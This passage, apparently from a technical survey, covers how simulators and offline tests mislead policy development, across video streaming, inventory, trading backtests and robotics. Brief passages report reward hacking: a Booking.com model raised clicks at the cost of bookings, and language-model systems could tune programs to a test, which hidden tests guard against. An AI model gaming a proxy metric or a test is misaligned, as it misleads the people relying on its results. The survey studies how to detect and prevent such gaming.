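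Such large samples are necessary because stalls are rare. Only 4% of the streams in the main Puffer trial had any. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of viewing to distinguish two controllers whose performance differs by 15%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a 5% difference would take nine times as much, or about 18 years of viewing. Puffer, with about 60 viewers at a time, would take almost four months to collect that much data, while YouTube, with an estimated 60 million, would take about ten seconds.

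The same noise makes training a controller by trial and error on real viewers slow, because the algorithm has to detect the effect of each small adjustment. Fugu avoids this problem by learning only to predict download times, which the server can measure seconds later.

### Recorded speeds depend on the old controller

Simulators for video controllers usually replay the download speeds from past sessions. After each chunk, they update the buffer, measured in seconds of video:

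new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size / recorded speed) + chunk length

This assumes the connection would have been equally fast whichever version the controller had chosen. In practice, a connection takes time to reach full speed, so small chunks often finish downloading before it does.

Suppose every download spends 0.2 seconds starting up and then runs at 10 megabits per second. A 2-megabit chunk takes 0.4 seconds, a logged speed of 5 megabits per second. An 8-megabit chunk takes 1 second, a logged speed of 8. If the log comes from a controller that sent only 2-megabit chunks, the simulator applies the speed of 5 to an 8-megabit chunk and predicts that it will take 8/5 = 1.6 seconds. A viewer with 1.2 seconds of video in the buffer would see a stall in the simulation but none in reality. The simulator therefore underrates controllers that send larger chunks than the one that produced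 the log. As in the Lucas critique, a relationship measured under one policy fails under another, though the cause here is network software rather than people's expectations.

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, use data from a randomised trial to correct this. They assume that the recorded speed depends on the controller's choice and on hidden conditions, such as the capacity of the connection, that the controller cannot affect. In the simplest case,

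recorded speed = a × u

where a depends on the size of the chunk and u is the hidden condition. Suppose viewers who always got small chunks averaged 5 megabits per second, and viewers who always got large ones averaged 8. Random assignment gives both groups the same average u, so a must be 8/5 = 1.6 times as high for large chunks. A viewer who got 3 megabits per second with small chunks would have got 4.8 with large ones. Without random assignment, the ratio could simply mean that people with better connections received larger chunks.

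CausalSim applies the same idea with neural networks. One network estimates the hidden conditions behind each download, and another uses this estimate to predict which controller was in use. Training continues until these predictions are no better than chance, because random assignment should give every controller the same mix of conditions. A third network predicts what would have happened under a different choice.

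Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions from 2020 and 2021, leaving out one controller at a time and predicting how often video would stall under it. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for a neural network without the correction. The correction matters less when the new controller makes choices similar to the old one's. In about 30% of cases, the uncorrected network predicted buffer levels slightly better than CausalSim did.

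The researchers also tested a prediction on new viewers. A controller called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and they suspected that its settings were poor. In two days they simulated more than 150 versions of the two controllers and chose a new version of BOLA1. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version, while ordinary replay of the same records predicted that the new version would stall 34% more than BBA. In a live trial, BBA stalled 43% more than the new version, with similar picture quality.

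The real advantage was smaller than the predicted one, as the optimiser's curse would suggest for a version picked from so many. However, Puffer's viewers had also changed between the two trials, and the team could test only one version live. The experiment does show that simulator error alone can reverse a ranking, since both simulators used the same records.

This suggests that a service can run fewer real experiments by running a randomised trial of a few policies, using the data to screen many more in simulation, and testing only the most promising live. This works only if the policy does not change the hidden conditions. For example, CausalSim could not evaluate a new way of routing data across the internet, because a different route has different conditions.

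### Replaying demand and computing jobs

Replay is more reliable when the recorded events would have happened whatever the policy did. If customers wanted 100 units of a product last week, they would probably have wanted 100 however many the shop had in stock. A simulator can calculate the result of any order the shop might have placed from the same record. With 80 units in stock, the shop sells 80 and misses 20 sales, and with 120 it sells 100 and has 20 left over.

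In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) built a simulator from Amazon's historical data and used it to train policies that decide how much stock to order. The simulator included uncertain delivery times and sales lost when a product ran out. Their best method beat both standard ordering formulas and ordinary trial-and-error learning, in simulation and in real deployments.

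The method assumes that the policy does not affect demand. When demand is fixed, stock levels follow from simple arithmetic, so the program can calculate how a small change to any order would have affected later profits instead of discovering it by trial and error. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) notes that this assumption also lets a simulation start from any stock level, including ones the business never had.

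The record must contain demand, not sales. If the shop stocked only 80 units when customers wanted 100, its sales record shows 80. A simulator that replayed sales would treat any stock above 80 as waste, and the new policy would learn to repeat the old one's shortages. This is the same mistake as replaying download speeds. Even demand depends partly on the stocking policy, because customers who keep finding empty shelves may stop coming back.

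Madeka and colleagues compared their method with Amazon's internal policies, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how impressive the improvement is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) calls the result an exciting case study, but its own code is public so that others can reproduce every policy it compares.

Google has had a similar success scheduling computing jobs. Its AlphaEvolve system uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping versions that score well. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved a rule in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve scored each version of the rule in a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads, and Google then deployed the resulting rule across all its machines.

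It probably transferred because a job needs the same amount of memory whichever machine it runs on. A simulator that replayed running times would be less reliable, because machines differ in speed and jobs on the same machine can slow one another down. Alomar and colleagues tested this problem on eight artificial servers of different speeds. An ordinary neural network's predictions of processing time had a median error of 124%, compared with 24% for CausalSim.

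Google's decision to deploy the rule is good evidence that it worked, but a randomised trial would better measure the size of the gain. Few similar projects have reached deployment. The survey compares AlphaEvolve with several other systems that optimise computing infrastructure in simulators or test programs. Some report tests on real clusters, but only AlphaEvolve reports use in production.

More recent work on evolved code also relies largely on benchmarks. In *ContextEvolve* (2026), a language-model system improved a load-balancing program. The system replaced a slow search with a zigzag pattern, like two captains picking teams in the order A, B, B, A. Later versions balanced the loads better but ran more slowly, until a final version recovered the speed. A score that ignored running time would have favoured the slower versions.

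*AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses hidden test cases to keep its language models from tuning a program to the test. In one task, which is to pack items into as few bins as possible, the hidden test has 100 sequences of 120 items. The models have access to the rules for generating the test items (sizes from 20 to 100, bins that hold 150) but not to the sequences themselves. This guards against programs that score well by chance on particular sequences, but not against simulator error, since items in a real warehouse may follow a different distribution.

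### Better predictions without more bookings

Websites often test a new model *offline* first, by checking its predictions against past behaviour. In 2019, Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez asked whether improvements in these tests predicted results in randomised trials at the travel website Booking.com. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, they examined 23 models that classify users or rank options. The correlation between offline improvement and the change in business results, such as the share of visitors who book, was −0.1.

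With 23 comparisons, the usual approximation gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relationship is still possible. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, notes that the existing models had already succeeded in earlier trials, which may have left little room for improvement. Motohashi also gives an example of how little a better model may change. The old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two then disagree in only 15% of cases, so most visitors would see no difference.

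Another explanation is that the offline score rewarded the wrong thing. In an example of reward hacking, one Booking.com model learned to increase clicks, a flawed proxy for bookings, by recommending hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but seeing so many near-identical options put them off booking.

Offline scores can also leave out how long a model takes to run. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a digest of the Booking.com paper, reports an experiment in which the company deliberately slowed its website. A slowdown of about 30% reduced bookings by about 0.5%. A model with a higher offline score could therefore lose money if it takes longer to run.

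Results from Amazon's product search were much more encouraging. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models on real customers. They merged each pair's results into a single list, so each customer effectively tried both models, and counted purchases. The best offline metrics matched the online winner in 94% of pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference.

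Amazon tested only whether its offline score identified the better model in each pair, while Booking.com tested whether larger offline gains brought larger business gains. Amazon's best scores were also based on what customers had bought, which is almost the same as the result it wanted to improve. Scores based on estimated purchase probabilities picked the winner in only 62% to 75% of pairs.

Amazon's purchase records depended on the old ranking, because customers rarely buy products they have not seen. The high agreement may therefore depend on the new models showing mostly the same products in a different order. A model that promoted products the old one had ranked low would be harder to judge from past purchases.

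### Simulated customers

Replay is even less suitable for an AI agent that talks to customers, because each reply depends on what the agent has just said. Developers can instead have a second language model play the customer. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulated and real settings into four kinds, which could affect a customer-service agent as follows:

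- **Observation:** the simulated customer explains the problem clearly, while a real one sends a blurry photo.
- **Action:** a refund goes through instantly in the test, but the real payment system rejects it.
- **Transition:** the simulated customer patiently answers a fifth question, while a real one has already left.
- **Reward:** the test counts a conversation as a success when the agent closes the case, even if the customer has to call again the next day.

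An agent tuned against simulated customers may learn to ask too many questions, because those customers don't lose patience. Developers can check for this by randomly assigning real customers to the original agent or the tuned one, then comparing the difference in results with the difference the simulation predicted.

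## Tests on held-out periods, environments and regimes

Few developers can try every candidate policy on real users or with real money, so most set aside some data or environments while they build a policy and test it on them afterwards. How well this *held-out test* detects a policy that did well by luck depends on how the developer splits the data and how often they look at the result.

### Holding out the latest years

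In a chronological hold-out, an analyst with ten years of prices might tune a strategy on the first eight and run the finished version once on the last two. If the score falls, the strategy may have been lucky in the first eight years or the market may have changed since then, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Two years is also a short test. The estimated annual Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of 0.71, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero scores above 0.5 about 24% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 1 scores below zero about 8% of the time.

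Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, list further objections to hold-out tests. Analysts usually know how markets behaved in the held-out years, and may let that knowledge shape the strategy without meaning to. Holding out the latest years also keeps the most relevant data out of the design, while holding out the earliest years tests the strategy on the least relevant data. They cite advice not to use a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

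Another objection to a hold-out is that it doesn't account for how many strategies the analyst tried. This matters less if the analyst tests only the final choice on the held-out data, and only once. The held-out score is then unbiased regardless of how many strategies the analyst tried, provided none of the earlier ones used the held-out data.

For a language model, the held-out period has to start after its training data end. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* goes further and argues that any test on historical data gives such models knowledge of the future. It proposes a real-time test of how well AI systems explain share returns around earnings announcements, using only what was known at the time. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of agents that trade on earnings and bad news, found that the best earnings prediction in its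 runs was recalled from training data. It recommends hiding the companies' identities and reporting results before and after the training cutoff separately. This avoids waiting for new data, but a recent model has only a few months of history after its cutoff to test on.

### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing repeats the hold-out test over successive periods. The analyst tunes the strategy on years 1 to 5 and records its returns in year 6, then tunes it again on years 2 to 6 and records its returns in year 7, and so on. With ten years of data, this gives five years of test returns, each from settings tuned only on earlier years. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Pardo's 1992 work with introducing the method and describes it as still the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

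A walk-forward test measures the whole routine of regular re-tuning, including whether it keeps up with gradual changes in the market. However, it covers only the one order in which events happened, and the first five years are never used for testing. An analyst who tries ten window lengths and reports the best is also overfitting to the walk-forward test.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes a check in which the analyst runs the entire research process, including the search for good settings, on artificial markets where returns are unpredictable. If the walk-forward results are still statistically significant, the process fails the check.

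### Purging and embargoes

Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing the history into blocks, holding out each in turn, and training on the rest. This works badly for financial data if outcomes overlap. If a model predicts returns over the next 20 days, the outcomes for two consecutive days share 19 of those 20 days, so training on one day gives the model most of the outcome for the next.

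*Purging* removes training examples whose outcomes overlap with those in the test block. If each outcome depends on returns over the following 20 days and the test block is days 201 to 300, the test outcomes depend on returns from day 202 to day 320. The analyst drops days 182 to 200 and days 301 to 319 from the training data. An *embargo* also removes some later days, such as 320 to 329, because market conditions persist, making neighbouring days similar even when their outcomes do not overlap.

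Everesteer asked AI agents to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days, and scored the rankings by their correlation with the true order. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), in 26 of the 28 runs where agents checked their models on randomly chosen days, they scored over 0.2 higher on those days than in Everesteer's private test.

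With validation days in chronological order, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private result, so keeping the days in order removed the typical inflation. When the instructions also required a gap between groups of days, no run's validation score was more than 0.049 above the private result. The gap's added effect is less clear because EconoTimes gives a median for one set of runs and a maximum for the other.

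### Testing every combination of blocks

*Combinatorial purged cross-validation* holds out several blocks at once and repeats the test for every possible combination. With four blocks, there are six ways to hold out two, and each block is in the test set three times. The results can therefore be joined into three test histories, each covering all four blocks. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks and held out eight at a time, which gave 45 splits and 36 test histories.

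These histories show how much the score depends on the training data, which a single walk-forward test cannot show. But most splits train on years that come after some of the test years, using data a trader would not yet have had, so the method is better at detecting a lucky score than at testing how a policy handles a change in the market.

Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared validation methods on artificial markets whose true behaviour they knew. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, the combinatorial method was best at limiting overfitting. That is a good reason to use it for choosing between strategies, though how well the result applies to real markets depends on how closely the artificial ones resemble them.

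### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues use a similar idea to ask how often the best strategy in a backtest turns out to be worse than the typical alternative. Suppose an analyst tests four strategies and divides their returns into four blocks of equal length.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 13% | −1% | −2% | 0% | 10% |
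| X | 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Y | 1% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Z | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

An ordinary backtest picks W. To check that choice, the analyst picks the winner on two of the blocks, finds its rank on the other two, and repeats this for all six splits. (The example uses total returns for simplicity, but the method also works with Sharpe ratios.)

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's return on the other blocks | Rank there, out of four |
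|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | W | −2% | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | W | −1% | 4th |
| 1 and 4 | W | −3% | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | X | 4% | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | Z | 0% | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | Y | 1% | 4th |

The winner ranks in the bottom half in five of the six splits, so the estimated *probability of backtest overfitting* is 5/6, or 83%. It also loses money in three of them. W's lead comes entirely from block 1, while X makes money in every block.

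If strategies have no skill and their returns are independent over time, the probability of overfitting is 50% on average, because performance in one half of the data doesn't predict performance in the other. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability is above 5%. In one of their examples, the selected strategies had Sharpe ratios from 1 to 3 on the data used to choose them, but about 78% of the ratios were negative on the other half, and the probability of overfitting was 74%. For a real investment strategy, only 3% of the ratios were negative and the probability was about 4%.

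*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* recommends 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits, and estimates that the resulting probability of overfitting is accurate to within one percentage point. That calculation treats the splits as independent, although they all rearrange the same 16 pieces of history. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises this overlap and notes that the method joins non-adjacent blocks, which can disrupt patterns that run from one day to the next.

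The probability of overfitting measures how reliable the choice between strategies is, not whether the chosen strategy is good. If an analyst tests 50 almost identical versions of a profitable strategy, their ranks will be close to random and the probability may be near 50%, even though any of them would make money. The probability can also be low for a bad strategy if the others tested are worse.

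The method needs only a record of each strategy's returns, so it works for any kind of policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) applied it to policies learned by trial and error and estimated the probability from their returns on held-out combinations of blocks.

### Testing in different regimes

A *regime* is a period with its own statistical behaviour, such as a calm market or a crash. The simplest regime test is to label past periods by regime and report the results for each regime separately. This can reveal that a strategy made all its money in a rising market. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, the agents mostly made the same trades as a simple bet on the news, so their returns rose with it in 2020 and fell with it in 2026, a difference that a pooled result would have hidden.

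Regime labels come from hindsight, since nobody knows on the first day of a crash how long it will last. A strategy that works well in each labelled period may still fail if it has to infer the current regime from the data available at the time.

The larger problem is that history contains few separate regimes. If only four crashes are on record, a strategy with a 50% chance of making money in each has a one in 16 chance of making money in all four, so about three of 45 independent strategies like this would pass the test. Even if only one strategy is tested and it makes money in all four crashes, its chance of losing money in the next could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that this chance is below 10%, the strategy would have to make money in 29 crashes in a row.

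Having few regimes also makes a strategy's long-run return uncertain. If its average annual return varies between regimes with standard deviation τ, and its returns within a regime have annual standard deviation σ, the standard error of its long-run average return is roughly

√(τ²/R + σ²/y)

where R is the number of regimes, taken to be equally long, and y is the number of years. With 20 years of data, four regimes, and τ and σ both at 10%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points a year. An analyst who ignored the regimes would calculate 2.2.

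Wang gets more information from one period by scoring individual decisions instead of the year's return. For each trade, Wang's program substitutes a random stock from the same sector 1,000 times, keeping the same day and direction, and compares the results. This shows whether an agent picked stocks better than chance in that market, but not how it would do in a different one.

### Generated markets and stress scenarios

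Developers can generate artificial markets to get more regimes. Daily returns might have a standard deviation of 0.5% in a calm market and 2% in a volatile one, while a jump market adds occasional sudden falls.

Tests on generated markets are most useful for strategies that make small, steady gains and rare large losses. Suppose a strategy gains 4 basis points on an ordinary day and loses 50% in a crash, and crashes happen on one day in 1,000. Ignoring compounding, it loses about 10% over 1,000 days on average. A hold-out of 500 trading days contains no crash 61% of the time, and the strategy then appears to earn 20%. A generated market can contain hundreds of crashes, but the developer has to decide how often they happen and how large they are, and the historical record is too short to establish either.

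Bailey and colleagues warn that a program that generates prices for testing may itself be overfitted or leave out important features. *The Dangers of Backtesting* nevertheless recommends testing on generated prices as well as historical data, because a strategy should be profitable in a wide range of scenarios, not only the one that happened.

*FORESIGHT-9* (2026) tests AI trading agents on nine invented stress scenarios, which all start from the same point and then follow different economic events. At each date, agents see only the information disclosed by then. Two simple rules, one dividing money equally and the other holding less of the more volatile assets, each beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. Many agents made money, so without the simple rules for comparison, the results would have looked like evidence of skill. Because the scenarios are invented, agents cannot rely on remembered history,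 but the scenarios share one design, so they provide less independent evidence than nine real crises would.

### New rooms and second simulators

In robotics, the equivalent of a held-out period is a room, object or terrain that the policy has not trained on. A robot that has memorised its training rooms will do badly in new ones. But new rooms in the same simulator have the same physics, so a policy that exploits flaws in that physics can still do well in them. For example, the navigation robots that learned to slide along walls in Habitat could have done so in any room it simulated.

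Many teams therefore run a finished policy in a second simulator before trying it on the robot. A policy that relies on an error in one simulator's handling of contact or friction will probably fail in another that handles them differently. The check is much cheaper than breaking a robot. It cannot reveal an error that both simulators share, and if the policy fails, the error may be in the second simulator.

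In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) used two simulators to train policies for Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot. In IsaacLab, they first trained a walking policy on a simplified robot with no joint friction, delays or motor force limits, along with a network to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in the second simulator, MuJoCo, which they had carefully matched to the real robot, and rewarded the policy for following the predicted poses. The new policy ran on Apollo without further training.

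MuJoCo served for training as well as for a final check, so the second policy could learn to cope with friction and delays that were absent from the first policy's training. The paper reports no success rates and no comparison with training in MuJoCo alone, so it shows that the approach can work but not how much it helps.

Morgenstein and colleagues also object to how teams usually choose a simulator for validation. Matching a simulator to a robot means measuring properties such as joint friction and control delay, and the resulting settings may not work in another simulator. Once a team has done this, supporting a second simulator often takes too much extra work. The team then avoids research that its simulator cannot handle, which they call "simulator lock-in".

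Lock-in also weakens the validation test. A team that keeps adjusting its policies until they pass in one simulator selects policies that suit that simulator's remaining errors, so passing becomes less reliable evidence that they will work on the real robot.

### How repeated use spoils a held-out test

An analyst who gets a poor result on held-out market data, adjusts the strategy and tests it again is using the held-out data to choose the strategy. *The Dangers of Backtesting* describes this as almost inevitable, because it is natural to adjust settings after a bad result. If the analyst tests ten independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero on a two-year hold-out, the highest annualised Sharpe ratio measured is expected to be about 1.1.

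One solution is to use each held-out dataset only once. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) tested neural networks that had been trained on large collections of numerical series. The researchers made all their development choices on data from 2023 and 2024, then locked their hypotheses and code before opening each of two further datasets once. The second dataset began after the release of every model tested, so none could have trained on it.

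Companies that test strategies continuously can't work this way. In *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) simulated an analyst who keeps rechecking 24 trading rules as new returns arrive and declares success whenever one passes an ordinary 5% significance test. None of the rules had any skill, but at least one passed in 94.5% of 3,000 simulated histories.

Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets. Each rule starts with one unit of imaginary money, and after t days it has

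(1 + λY₁) × (1 + λY₂) × … × (1 + λYₜ)

where Y is the rule's return for the day after costs, scaled and capped to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the share of the money bet on it. (The actual test averages the results for five fixed values of λ.) If the rule has no skill, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever multiplying the money by K is at most 1/K. With 24 rules and a total error rate of 5%, each rule must multiply its money by 480, because 24/480 is 5%. The analyst can look at the results every day without raising that error rate.

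A revised rule counts as a new one and needs its own share of the 5%, and the share given to an abandoned rule cannot be reused. The method adjusts for every attempt, much as the deflated Sharpe ratio does, but before the results are known.

No rule passed in the simulations where no rule had skill, but the test is slow. When Benhamou and colleagues gave one rule a real advantage worth 14.4% a year before costs, the test detected it in 70.1% of simulations, and the median detection took 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. On real prices from January 2015 to May 2026, with a cost of 5 basis points per dollar traded, none of the 24 rules passed. A pass would show only that a rule had an advantage at some point after its registration, and that advantage may have since disappeared.

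### Held-out data without trading costs

Testing on new data cannot reveal a cost that the simulator always leaves out, as the example of strategies A and B showed. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* used purging, an embargo and 36 test histories, but ignored trading costs and management fees in all of them. The histories can show how consistently the paper's methods performed before costs, but not whether an investor would have made money.

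The probability of overfitting also fails to detect missing trading costs. If A earns more than B in every block of data when the backtest omits those costs, A wins on every half used for selection and ranks first on the corresponding test half, so the probability of overfitting is zero. But if the analyst includes a cost of 10 basis points per round trip before splitting the data, B wins every time.

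## Training policies that depend less on the simulator's errors

A good test can identify a policy that relies on the simulator's errors, but the developer still has to train one that doesn't. Some training methods make the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors without changing the simulator. Others use real data, or a known fact about the real setting, to correct the errors that a policy would exploit.

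### Many versions of one simulator

In *domain randomisation*, the training program draws new settings, such as masses, friction and camera angle, at the start of each simulated run. The optimiser searches for the policy with the highest average score over the range of settings, so a trick that works at only one value of friction adds little.

The method would also work for strategies A and B. If a backtest draws the cost of a round trip uniformly from 0 to 15 basis points, A earns 1.25% a year on average and B earns 5.25%, so the optimiser picks B even if the true cost is unknown.

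In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to dig steel obstacles out of the ground with a 12-ton excavator. The policy uses maps of the ground's height and the visible obstacle to choose where to dig, how deep, and how far to drag the bucket. The simulator modelled the soil crudely, as cubes about 20 centimetres wide. The training program varied the cubes' size, mass and friction, the camera's position and errors, and the obstacle's mass, friction and shape.

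The policy succeeded in more than 90% of trials on the real excavator, with no further training. A policy trained with only minor variation, such as in the obstacle's starting position, succeeded in less than 20%. The paper's list of settings describes an obstacle without randomisation as a single box, whereas the real obstacles were I-shaped and L-shaped. The second policy had therefore not been trained on the right shapes, so simulator error may not explain the whole gap.

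Kadokawa and colleagues then left out one group of factors at a time and tested the resulting policies on seven obstacle shapes in simulation.

| What varied during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Soil, obstacle and camera | 91.2% |
| Soil and obstacle | 76.5% |
| Soil and camera | 69.2% |
| Obstacle and camera | 61.4% |
| Minor factors only | 32.5% |

These tests used the fully randomised simulator, which favours the policy trained in it. They suggest that varying the soil and the obstacle matters more than varying the camera.

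Randomisation works best if the range of settings includes the real one. To check their range, the team gave the same digging commands to the real excavator and to simulators with different soil masses, and the simulated bucket paths spanned the real ones. Randomisation cannot correct an error that every version of the simulator shares, such as legs modelled as massless.

### A rule for when to stop

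Muratore and colleagues turned the simulation optimisation bias, their measure of how far a policy overfits the simulators it trained on, into a rule for ending training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from the candidate and train it further, which produces a reference policy specialised in that set.
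3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's own simulators, with the same starting positions and random noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Resample these differences many times to find an upper confidence limit for their average.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

If further training on new simulators hardly improves the candidate policy, it did not depend much on the simulators it was trained on. In theory, the expected difference in performance between the reference policies and the candidate equals the simulation optimisation bias plus the candidate's true shortfall from the best policy. Neither can be negative, so a small difference means both are small. This holds only if the reference policies are the best possible for their simulators. A weak optimiser may fail to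 improve on a poor candidate, which also makes the difference small.

The team tested SPOTA on two machines, a tilting plate that keeps a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but failed in 38 of 40 trials on the real plate and in all ten on the real cart. SPOTA's policies mostly worked, but so did those from EPOpt, a method that randomises the simulator and concentrates on the worst cases without SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the stopping rule.

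SPOTA also needs a lot of computing. With ten reference policies and five rounds, a developer would run 55 training sessions to get one policy. The guarantee covers only machines drawn from the same range as the simulators, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure a real machine lies within it.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

A learned simulator often has no physical settings to vary. Developers can instead train several networks on the same data and penalise the policy wherever their predictions differ:

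penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

Disagreement might be measured as the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictions tend to be similar where the networks had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere, so the penalty keeps the policy close to situations that the data covers well.

Suppose three networks predict that a shortcut will earn 9, 5 and 1, and all three predict 4 for the usual route. The shortcut has the higher average, 5, but its standard deviation is 4. With λ at 1, subtracting λ times the standard deviation lowers the shortcut's score to 1, while the usual route's stays at 4, so the optimiser selects the usual route.

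If the penalty is large enough, it rules out simulator exploitation. Assume that the simulated rewards are correct and that, in every situation, the penalty is at least γ times the error in the expected value of the next state. The penalties along a policy's path then add up to at least the gap between its simulated value Ĵ(π) and its true value J(π). Write W(π) for that total penalty and π̂ for the policy with the highest penalised score. For any other policy π,

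J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − W(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − W(π) ≥ J(π) − 2W(π)

A policy chosen for the highest simulated return can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the simulator's largest error on any policy. If we first subtract from each policy's simulated return a penalty at least as large as the simulator's error on that policy, the shortfall is at most twice the penalty on the best policy, however large the errors on other policies are.

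The guarantee fails if the networks are all wrong in the same way. If all three predict 9 for a shortcut that leads through a solid wall, their disagreement is zero and the penalty disappears. Shared errors are likely, because the networks usually have the same design and learn from the same recordings. Networks trained only on recordings of a robot that never falls, as in one of Singh's experiments, could all predict that it will stay upright.

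In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) compared the spread among a learned simulator's random predictions with its error. For a small simulator of a humanoid robot, the spread was only 0.275 times the error, compared with 0.665 for a much larger simulator. They call the small one "confidently wrong". Policies trained entirely in small simulators of this type failed every real trial on three different robots. The spread came from repeated predictions by one network, not several, but a penalty based on it would also have been too small.

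Another option is to train a separate network to recognise bad predictions. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared short simulated videos of a robot with recordings of what really followed the same actions. They scored each simulated video from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content that doesn't match what happened, and trained a network to predict the score without the recording. During policy training, the reward becomes

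(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward, H is the predicted hallucination score and α is the strength of the penalty. Unlike disagreement, H can be high when several simulators would make the same mistake, provided the scoring network has learned to recognise it.

On a real humanoid, the resulting policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across two tasks. The policy it started from succeeded in 27, and one trained with a rival method succeeded in 29, only three fewer. On a simulated benchmark, the average success rates were 63.7% for the resulting policy, 48.7% for the starting policy and 60.9% for the rival method. The comparison with the rival method is not entirely fair, because Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of benchmark tasks and ran the rival method without its usual step of updating the simulator as the policy changes.

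### A policy that searches for errors

Penalties avoid the simulator's weak spots, whereas Dann and colleagues try to find and correct them. They want the simulator M̂ that minimises

max over π of | V(π, M) − V(π, M̂) |

where V(π, M) is the policy's value in the true environment M. In other words, they judge a simulator by the policy whose value it gets most wrong.

Checking every policy is impossible, so they train one to find errors. Its reward at each step is the distance between the next state that the simulator predicts and the one that really follows. They prove that

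largest value gap ≤ γ × L × highest total error that any policy can collect

where L limits how quickly a policy's simulated value changes from one state to another nearby. The adversarial policy runs in the true environment, a second network estimates where the simulator is wrong, and the simulator trains on the new data. The cycle then repeats.

In one demonstration, an agent must pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blows. Random movement produced too little data about the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind there incorrectly. The error-seeking method collected more data in front of the gap, which corrected the prediction.

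On five control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error rose on one task, a pendulum, because the simulator became more accurate in sensitive situations but less accurate in ordinary ones. Some of the gain comes from collecting better data, since the standard simulators had been trained only on the initial data, which contained few sensitive situations.

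Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. On four tasks these policies came close to the best possible score in the true environment, while policies trained in an ordinary learned simulator failed on three. However, the "true" environments were conventional simulators, and the method took a million steps in each. A physical robot acting 50 times a second would need more than five hours to take that many steps, and the method would be steering it into situations that the simulator can't predict.

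### Tuning the simulator for real performance

The most accurate simulator setting does not always produce the best policy. In the earlier share order example, market impact grew with the square root of the order's size, and profit peaked at 32,400 shares, where the impact was 36 basis points. Suppose the simulator can only make impact proportional to order size.

| Simulated impact per 1% of daily volume | Simulated impact of the best order | Order chosen | True profit |
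|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 basis points | 36 basis points (correct) | 24,300 shares | $2,773 |
| 8.3 basis points | 27 basis points (too low) | 32,400 shares | $2,916 |

The setting that understates the cost of the best order leads to that order, while the setting that predicts its cost correctly does not, because the first setting correctly predicts how much each extra share adds to the total cost.

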